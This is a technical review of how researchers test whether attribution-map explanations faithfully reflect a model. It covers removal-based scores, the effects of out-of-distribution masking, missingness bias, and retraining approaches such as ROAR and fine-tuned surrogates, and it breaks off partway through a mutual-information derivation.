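# Fine-tuned surrogate models as references for testing the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations

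## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and how is it tested?

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The most common kind marks the parts of the input that mattered most, such as a few words in a text or a region of a photograph. Developers use these explanations to find out whether a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data, and clinicians use them to check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses an explanation method to pick those reasons.

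An explanation is useful only if it accurately describes what the model did. Researchers usually test this by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measuring how the output changes. Some newer tests give these altered inputs to a fine-tuned surrogate instead of the model itself. The surrogate is a copy of the model trained further on inputs with random parts missing.

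Suppose a classifier reads film reviews and outputs probabilities for "negative" and "positive". For the review "Lovely to look at, but the story is dull", it gives 0.90 to "negative". An *explainer* is a method that takes a trained model and one input and scores how much each input feature (here, each word) mattered to the output. These scores form an *attribution map*. The *explanation size* is the number, or share, of words chosen to count as the explanation. A *mask* assigns each feature a zero or a one to specify which features to remove and which to keep. If "dull" has the highest score and the explanation size is one, the mask singles out "dull".

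In images, the features are pixels or patches of pixels. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, their explainer, LIME, produced a map highlighting the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 12 suggested that the classifier was using snow before they saw any maps, and 25 did so afterwards.

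### Faithful is not the same as convincing

The husky map describes the classifier correctly, even though it looks wrong to anyone who knows what a wolf is. A map that highlighted the animal's muzzle would look sensible but misrepresent the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge is given a persuasive but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

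Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's opinion of an explanation should not be part of a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

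Comparison with human annotation has the same defect. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a map that includes the road scores worse against a box drawn around the car. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a map can match the annotators' box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

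The gap also appears in measurements. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. Using the same model on film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine its representations of words. Attention agreed better with the annotators, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Yet deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129. Choosing the explainer that agreed better with people would therefore have meant choosing the one whose top words affected the model less.

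Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who searches long enough can always find an input where the two disagree. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explainer is on a particular model and particular inputs. Answering that requires a metric, and most metrics in use are based on removing parts of the input.

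### The removal test

An attribution map implies that some features mattered more than others, and the basic way to test this is to remove features.

1. Run the explainer on a test input to get an attribution map.
2. Fix an explanation size and turn the map into a mask, usually by taking the *k* highest-scoring features.
3. Make two damaged copies of the input, one with the explanation missing and one with everything except the explanation missing.
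4. Put both copies to a model and compare its outputs with the output for the intact input.
5. Average over many inputs, then repeat for every explainer under comparison and for a random ordering of the features.

Most models accept only full-size inputs, so experimenters have to choose how to represent a missing feature. In images, they set pixels to black or grey, blur them, or fill them with noise. In text, they delete the word or replace it with a special placeholder.

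The scores *Fid+* and *Fid-*, which come from work on graph-shaped data, count correct answers. Let $x_i$ be an input from the test set $\mathcal{T}$, $y_i$ its true label, $f(x_i)$ the label the model outputs, and $m_i$ a mask with ones at the features in the explanation. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication feature by feature, so $x_i \odot m_i$ is the explanation alone and $x_i - x_i \odot m_i$ is the input without it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, write the scores as

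$$Fid^{+} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f(x_i)\big) - \mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f(x_i - x_i \odot m_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$Fid^{-} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f(x_i)\big) - \mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f(x_i \odot m_i)\big)\Big]$$

Fid+ is the drop in the model's accuracy when the part of the input identified by the explanation is removed, and Fid- is the drop when everything else is removed. A higher Fid+ and a lower Fid- indicate a more faithful explanation.

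DeYoung and colleagues use the same two damaged inputs but read off a probability. With $p_j(x)$ for the probability of class $j$, where $j$ is the class the model picks on the intact input, and $r$ for the features in the explanation,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_j(x) - p_j(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_j(x) - p_j(r).$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good. A negative score means the model became more confident after the features identified as important were removed. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a low score means that the explanation is sufficient.

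The model scores the full review 0.90 for "negative", the review without "dull" 0.30, and "dull" alone 0.85. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. These values are about what one would hope for from a single word.

In the accuracy version, if the review really is negative, removing "dull" flips the model's label because "positive" now gets 0.70, so the review contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to Fid+. With "dull" alone, the label stays "negative" and the review contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to Fid-. Both are the best possible values. However, this version registers only whether the predicted class changes. If the model had given "negative" 0.55 without "dull", comprehensiveness would still have been a respectable 0.35, but the contribution to Fid+ would have been 0. If it had given "negative" 0.05, comprehensiveness would have been 0.85, and the contribution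 would have stayed at 1. Averaging over hundreds of reviews gives a usable score, though *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey that defines both versions, rates the probability version as more sensitive.

Using the true label $y_i$ can penalize a good explanation when the model is wrong. Suppose the review was positive and the model misclassified it because of "dull". The explanation is as good as before, but the first indicator is now 0 and removing "dull" makes the model correct, so the contribution to Fid+ is 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible. Another of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules addresses this kind of case. It says that tests of faithfulness should avoid human-provided labels, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls $y_i$ the original prediction, and *Zorro* (2021), also on explaining graph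 networks, compares each new label with the model's own earlier one. Under that reading, the misclassified review contributes 1. The choice hardly matters for a classifier that is nearly always correct, but it could for a weak one.

### From one mask to a curve

All of these scores depend on explanation size. *Zorro* notes that an explainer could return the whole input as the explanation and get the maximum Fid+. Comparisons therefore make sense only at equal size, and the choice of size is somewhat arbitrary. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human annotations in each dataset, so human judgment still affects how many words are removed, though not which ones.

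The alternative is to remove features step by step and record the whole curve. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the order *most relevant first*, or MoRF. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, starting from the top of the ranking, for 100 steps, by which point 15.7% of the image had gone. If $s(x^{(k)})$ is the model's score for the class after $k$ steps, their summary of the curve is the average drop,

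$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and the angle brackets denote an average over images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A good map makes the score fall early and so leaves a large area above the curve. DeYoung and colleagues carried the idea over to text by averaging comprehensiveness, and likewise sufficiency, over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

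*Least relevant first* (LeRF) removes pixels in the opposite order from MoRF, and with a good map, the output stays steady for as long as possible. The *deletion* and *insertion* curves of Petsiuk and colleagues are closely related to these tests. Deletion is MoRF scored by the area under the probability curve, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first. In reverse, it produces the same images as LeRF if both fill in removed pixels the same way.

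| Score | What goes missing | Quantity | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | the explanation | fall in accuracy | higher |
| Fid- | everything else | fall in accuracy | lower |
| Comprehensiveness | the explanation | fall in probability | higher |
| Sufficiency | everything else | fall in probability | lower |
| MoRF | top features first | area over the class-score curve | higher |
| LeRF | bottom features first | output at each step | slow fall |
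| Deletion | top features first | area under the probability curve | lower |
| Insertion | everything, then top features return first | area under the probability curve | higher |

The table gives the usual conventions, but papers depart from them, so readers have to look up the formula behind each faithfulness score. *TimeREISE* (2022), on time-series data, computes deletion and insertion curves from accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but counts labels instead of using probabilities, and its sufficiency score rises when the label survives, which reverses the usual direction. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. The probability versions are still common, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them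 to language models with some attention layers removed.

The scores can also disagree when everyone uses the standard formulas. A review might contain both "dull" and "clumsy", with either word alone enough for a confident "negative". An explanation that highlights only "dull" then has poor comprehensiveness, because removing the word changes almost nothing, but excellent sufficiency, because keeping only that word preserves the output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this not to measurement error but to the scores testing different claims: that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. Highlighting a word doesn't show which claim is meant. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a related weakness in heat maps generally, which assume that the parts of an input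 contribute independently of one another, as "dull" and "clumsy" do not.

### Which model answers?

The *reference model* is the model that receives the masked inputs in step 4 of the test. Its response decides the score, and every formula above needs one. The obvious choice is the *original model*, the one whose predictions need explaining, with its weights unchanged. Samek, Petsiuk, DeYoung and their co-authors all use it. But it saw no masked inputs in training, so its output may be a response to the masking itself. On one synthetic dataset in the 2020 graph survey, removing a random 30% of the connections lowered the model's predicted probability by 0.49, a larger drop than when three of the explainers chose which 30% to remove. The survey attributes this to the design of the explainers, but the model's sensitivity to random removal may also be a cause.

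Two methods use other reference models. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) trains a new model for each explainer on data with that explainer's top features removed. F-Fidelity (Fine-tuned Fidelity), by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes one copy of the original model on randomly masked inputs and uses it to score every explainer.

Both replace the model that the explanation was about. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave ROAR out of their formal framework, which covers tests that vary the input and hold the model fixed. A fine-tuned copy also has different weights, so applying its results to the original model requires further argument. The term "surrogate" can also mislead. In work on LIME, such as Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, a surrogate is a simple model that is fitted to the original's outputs near one input and serves as the explanation itself. A fine-tuned surrogate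 is instead a full-sized copy used only to score explanations produced separately.

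## Why can the original model mislead when features are removed?

A convolutional network, a kind of image classifier that slides small filters across a picture, needs a value at every pixel. When a patch is set to black, the filters still respond to the edges of the black square as they would to any other edges. Photographs rarely contain such squares, so the network hasn't learned to ignore them. The masked picture is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning that it is unlike the training data, and the model's output for it is unreliable.

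Text has the same problem. If an experimenter replaces a word with a placeholder, or *mask token*, a classifier whose training for the task didn't include that token hasn't learned what to output for it. Deleting the word instead can leave a sentence nobody would write. The experimenter can't rely on the model's confidence to detect the problem. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise.

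In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out the most prominent, least prominent or randomly chosen regions of a flatworm photograph. The convolutional network ResNet-50 misclassified the image every time, with answers such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in scattered black squares, but it doesn't show which parts of the flatworm mattered.

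### One fall in accuracy, two causes

When a model does worse on masked inputs, some of the fall comes from lost information and some from the unfamiliar look of the input. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, prove a result that makes the mixture explicit. Let $f$ be the model's output on intact inputs and $f_S$ its output when only the features in a set $S$ remain. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label $Y$. Applying their theorem to the intact input and to the masked one, and subtracting, gives

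$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f_S)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f)] = \underbrace{I(f,Y) - I(f_S,Y)}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{CE(f_S) - CE(f)}_{\text{added calibration error}}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the true label. $CE$ is calibration error, the mismatch between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right. A removal test is meant to measure the first bracketed term, but it measures the sum. Decker and colleagues found that common classifiers for tables and images were badly calibrated under the kinds of masking that explainers use.

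Even the first bracket measures the information in the model's output, not in the pixels that remain. If the model labels masked photographs of every animal "crossword puzzle", its output contains no information about the animal, however much of it is still visible.

One way to estimate how much information remains after masking is to fine-tune a copy of the model on masked inputs and measure its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues did this for six networks, setting 5% or 10% of each input to zero and comparing the original model's accuracy with the fine-tuned copy's. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes; Boiler, a set of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults; and SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The networks included a ResNet and a CNN, which are convolutional; LSTMs, which process a sequence in order; and Transformers, which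 use attention to combine all parts of the input (ViT is the version for images).

| Data and network | Original: 0% masked | 5% | 10% | Fine-tuned: 0% masked | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.23 | 56.70 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 73.12 | 72.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 50.25 | 46.19 | 39.87 | 46.91 | 47.05 | 47.30 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.14 | 67.78 | 61.53 | 77.22 | 72.64 | 73.19 |
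| Boiler, CNN | 82.22 | 68.89 | 57.92 | 86.39 | 74.03 | 63.89 |
| SST2, LSTM | 82.45 | 80.28 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 80.16 | 79.24 |
| SST2, Transformer | 80.85 | 77.29 | 73.28 | 80.73 | 81.08 | 78.90 |

The ResNet loses 31 points when a tenth of the pixels are removed. Its fine-tuned copy loses only 0.13 of a point, so the masked photographs still contain nearly everything needed to classify them. Almost all of the original's loss must therefore come from its reaction to the masking. The copy may use different pixels than the original did, so this result doesn't show which pixels the original relied on. The Boiler CNN's results are harder to interpret. Its copy also loses more than 22 points, but the LSTM's copy loses only four on the same data, which suggests that fine-tuning had not fully adapted the CNN to the masks.

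On SST2, the original LSTM loses under three points, and fine-tuning does not reduce that loss. The drop therefore looks like a real loss of information, and the original model is an adequate reference for light masking. But the Transformer in the same study loses 7.6 points at 10% masking, while its fine-tuned copy loses 1.8, so most of its drop is also an effect of unfamiliar inputs. Zheng and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they conclude that text models are naturally robust and that simpler tests may be enough for them.

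Masking inputs at random, at the same rate as the planned test, and measuring accuracy is safer than assuming that the original model can be trusted on masked text but not on masked images. A small drop in accuracy means that the unfamiliarity of masked inputs can't be doing much damage on average. A large drop could come from unfamiliarity or from lost information, and telling them apart requires training a copy of the model on masked inputs. The rates need to match because good accuracy at 10% masking is no evidence about a sufficiency test, which may delete 95% of the words.

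### How a random map can beat a good one

The model's reaction to holes does harm mainly when it lowers accuracy more for some explainers than for others. Suppose a good map and a random map each mark 5% of an image. Removing the good map's pixels lowers the model's accuracy by 20 points through lost information and 10 through unfamiliarity, for a Fid+ of 0.30. Removing the random map's pixels lowers accuracy by only 2 points through lost information, but by another 35 through unfamiliarity, because the holes are scattered across the image and disturb the filters everywhere. The random map therefore gets a Fid+ of 0.37, higher than the good map's.

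Zheng and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. They took maps from GradCAM, an explainer that produces smooth heat maps from a network's internal activity, and mixed in more and more noise until the maps were entirely random. A sound test should give lower scores as the noise increases, which would be a correlation of −1 on their measure. With the original ResNet on CIFAR-100, the correlation for Fid+ was +0.81, so noisier maps generally scored better. Fid- ranked the same maps correctly. The shape of the masks is a plausible reason, since GradCAM tends to mark one compact region and noise breaks it up. Fid+ with the original model doesn't always fail this way, since its correlation was −0.97 on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

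### Missingness bias

Besides adding random errors, masking can push the model's output towards particular classes, an effect that Jain and colleagues named *missingness bias*. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. They compared it with a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out.

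When half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues used a dictionary database that groups related concepts to measure how close in meaning the new predictions were to the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to it. When patches were omitted from the transformer's input, it mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

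Changing the colour of the patches didn't help. The average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of what was there, so it isn't fully missing. Masking also affected the recognition of objects outside the mask. In 21,634 photographs containing people, blacking out the people changed a ResNet's list of the *other* objects more often than omitting the same patches changed a transformer's.

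These 2022 results are from older networks, but newer measurements agree. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a larger vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified an intact scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view. Predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Black patches can therefore still bias a transformer's predictions, though less than a convolutional network's. With patches blacked out, Jain and colleagues' small transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than with the patches omitted.

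Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class before and after random masking. If $q(c)$ is the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $q'(c)$ the share after masking, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'(c)\,\log\frac{q'(c)}{q(c)}.$$

A score of zero means no shift. A model that classifies 50% of intact scans and 90% of masked scans as healthy scores about 0.37. The measure compares only totals, so it misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching to and from healthy.

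Sridhar and colleagues also tested the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". After they fine-tuned it on inputs with half the words masked, its bias was still 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on another. The same treatment reduced the brain-scan model's bias to 0.0007. They still regard much of the bias as a superficial skew in the outputs, which a correction applied to the frozen model can reduce.

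*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural text can also provoke unrelated behaviour in generative language models, such as a refusal. *Comprehensiveness* relies on a fall in the answer's probability reflecting the missing words, but a chat model that refuses a garbled question gives its earlier answer almost no probability, whichever words were removed. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) share this concern about removing whole words from inputs to Llama and Mistral models, and use softer masking instead.

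### When the explainer masks inputs too

Some explainers also depend on masked inputs, so masking can distort an explanation before anyone tests it. LIME switches patches of an image on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours for the switched-off patches and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would, so the patches LIME ranked as important depended largely on an arbitrary choice of colour.

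They then removed the top patches in each map and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, they used four kinds of map: its own LIME maps, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of the transformer, and random ones. All four changed its predictions at about the same rate. For the transformer, its own maps changed the most predictions, followed by those of an identical transformer trained from a different random start. The random and ResNet maps had little effect.

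After the ResNet was retrained with half the patches removed, tests on it also distinguished the maps, and its own maps scored highest. Retraining improved both the maps and the test, because LIME was now explaining the retrained network as well as being tested on it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the maps and how much from the test.

### What did the model learn, and what did it start with?

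In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to the idea of two causes, which they trace to the paper that introduced ROAR. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the experimenter replaced some features and the output changed. In their view, asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model with different training.

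Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on an input unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on factors such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the settings the designer chose. They call explanations that rely on such outputs *socially misaligned*, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

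Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for that token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two training runs both give "dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative. If the first happens to give the mask token 0.8 and the second 0.3, the importance of "dull" is 0.1 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

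The objection to "two causes" is right about what a single trained model does, but it doesn't fix the removal test. The test uses masked inputs to find out what drove the output on the intact input. If random deletions change the output as much as well-chosen ones, the test can't show this, whatever we call the reason.

To test how unfamiliar different masks are to a model, Hase and colleagues trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa from ten random starts each, on SST2 and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways: replacing them with the mask token, blocking the model's attention to them, deleting them, setting their internal vectors to zero, and averaging over likely substitutes. The mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST2, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with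 zero vectors than with the mask token. BERT's pretraining uses mask tokens, which probably helps it handle them. Zheng and colleagues replaced text with zeros, so their Transformer's performance might have fallen less with a different replacement.

The proposed remedy, *Counterfactual Training*, trains the model on batches that contain each example and a masked copy of it. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised BERT's accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. Most of the differences between masking methods disappeared.

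Counterfactual Training also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues searched for good explanations by trying many random masks for each input and keeping the best. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best masks fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points after the training. They attribute such differences to the standard model's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which makes it easy to find some set of words whose removal sends its confidence to zero. A model trained with most words missing may also learn to rely on more of them, so that no single set matters as much. The experiments show that the scores depend strongly on the model's familiarity with masks. They don't directly measure how much an explanation changes from one random start to another, and Hase and colleagues say that their training may not completely remove the influence of the random start.

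### Comparing with a random attribution

An easy safeguard is to score random maps alongside the real ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) based this advice on an experiment in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained BERT on reviews from one source, then tested five explainers on reviews from that source and two others. They expected faithfulness to drop on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose.

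For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of an explainer called DeepLift, scored here from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Random attribution rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead over random attribution was therefore 0.04 on all three datasets, and its apparent improvement came entirely from the model being easier to disturb on film reviews.

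Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an explainer on unfamiliar text only if it beats the random baseline, and trusting it more the further ahead it is. Several explainers fail this test. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random attribution scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention weights. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 0.51, and they beat random attribution in every pairing. The test is worth running on familiar text too, since DeepLift scored below random attribution on grocery reviews even when the model had trained on them.

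The random baseline can show that a test is bad, but subtracting the random score doesn't reliably fix it. The subtraction removes the effect of unfamiliarity only if random masks are exactly as unfamiliar to the model as the explainer's masks, and scattered pixels are not as unfamiliar as one compact region, or vice versa. When the model's reaction to holes is much larger than any other effect, as in the patch-removal test on ResNet-50, the subtraction leaves every map with a score close to zero, so the maps can't be ranked.

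## Does retraining the model for each explanation method solve the problem?

One way to make masked inputs familiar is to train a new model on inputs with the same kind of holes as the test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into ROAR, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on the intact images, and run the explainer on every image in the training set and the test set.
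2. Choose a share *t* of the pixels. In each image, replace the top-ranked share *t* with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get five models, and average their accuracies, since training runs differ by chance.
6. Do the same for other values of *t* and for every other explainer, including a random ranking of the pixels.

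An explainer scores better when the retrained model's accuracy is lower. Retraining gives the model a chance to learn that average-coloured pixels are uninformative, so if it still fails, the cause should be missing information rather than the unfamiliar look of the replaced pixels.

Retraining makes a large difference when pixels are removed at random. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test photographs, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs with 90% of their pixels replaced still reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original model lost.

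They then compared explainers on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). *Gradient* maps measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Guided Backprop* is a version that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. *Integrated Gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. *SmoothGrad-Squared* and *VarGrad* add random noise to the photograph 15 times, compute a map each time, and take the average square or the variance, respectively. An edge filter, which marks outlines without using the model, served as a second control alongside the random ranking. The table gives the percent accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed.

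| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of gradients) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (of gradients) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

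Gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients all did less damage than random removal. On the original model, the same three had appeared to work.

Part of their poor result comes from the sign of the scores. If brightening a pixel would lower the class score, the pixel gets a negative gradient and goes to the bottom of the ranking, although the model clearly responds to it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, so that only their size counted, all three explainers did slightly better than random. So the much-quoted finding that popular explainers are no better than chance depends partly on how the scores are ranked.

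To check the test itself, they made artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each input has 16 features, generated as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features carry the label. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, with the other twelve first. A linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held until the removals reached the informative four.

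They count this as a success for ROAR, but the formula also allows a less favorable interpretation. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" ones to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. Such a model depends on all 16 features, which is why its accuracy falls when features are removed without retraining. Retraining hides this dependence because the new model learns to cancel the noise with the remaining features. ROAR found the features that carry information about the label, which are not necessarily all the features that the original model used.

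### Redundant features let the new model recover

The same kind of recovery happens when two features carry the same information. Suppose the original model relies only on "dull" in the review that calls a film both "dull" and "clumsy". A faithful explainer marks "dull", and ROAR deletes such words throughout the training data. The new model then learns to use words like "clumsy" instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful explainer gets a bad score.

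Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is partly why they test at several removal levels. They expect accuracy to fall abruptly once the last member of a redundant group is removed. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) conclude that ordinary ROAR can only show that an explainer is faithful to some degree. It shows this when removing the inputs an explainer ranks highest hurts the retrained model clearly more than removing random ones. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

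Their version, *Recursive ROAR*, masks words in rounds. After each round, they train a new model on the masked texts, run the explainer on it, and mask another tenth of the words, leaving the earlier masks in place. In the example, the first round masks "dull". The second model relies on "clumsy", so a faithful explainer marks "clumsy", and the second round masks it too.

Madsen and colleagues tried both versions on the artificial data above, with the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the correct removal order, and ordinary ROAR did worse. They also trained models to detect diabetes from hospital records, which average about 2,200 words and contain many redundancies. On these records, gradient explanations beat random removal only with recursive ROAR.

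The overall score is the area between the accuracy curve for random removal and the explainer's curve, divided by the largest possible area, which an explainer would get if performance dropped to its lowest level at once. A score of 0% means the explainer did as well as random removal, and a negative score means it did worse. No explainer was consistently best across eight text datasets with LSTM and RoBERTa models. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa and −13.9% with the LSTM. An explainer's good result on one model is therefore poor evidence that it will do well on another.

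Masking a tenth of the words per round saves training runs but doesn't account for all the redundancy between words. With RoBERTa on the diabetes records, masking about 51 words in one round by Integrated Gradients lowered performance to 65%. Masking only ten words, one per round, and recomputing the map after each lowered it further, to 55%.

Recursion also changes what the test measures. Each round applies the explainer to a newly trained model, so the final score describes the explainer's performance across a series of models and can't be used to judge a single attribution map of one model.

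### The shape of the mask can give away the class

Retraining also creates a new problem called *information leakage*, in which a model trained on masked inputs learns from the masks themselves. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is in the left or the right half of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, so ROAR covers part of the left half in one class and part of the right half in the other. The new model can get every answer right from the position of the mask. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, so a good explainer gets the worst possible score.

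Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who give this example, use mutual information to separate the leak from the pixels. Let $Y$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the picture after removal. The information about the class in the picture and the mask together is the same whichever of the two one counts first:

$$I(x';Y) + I(M;Y \mid x') = I(M;Y) + I(x';Y \mid M).$$

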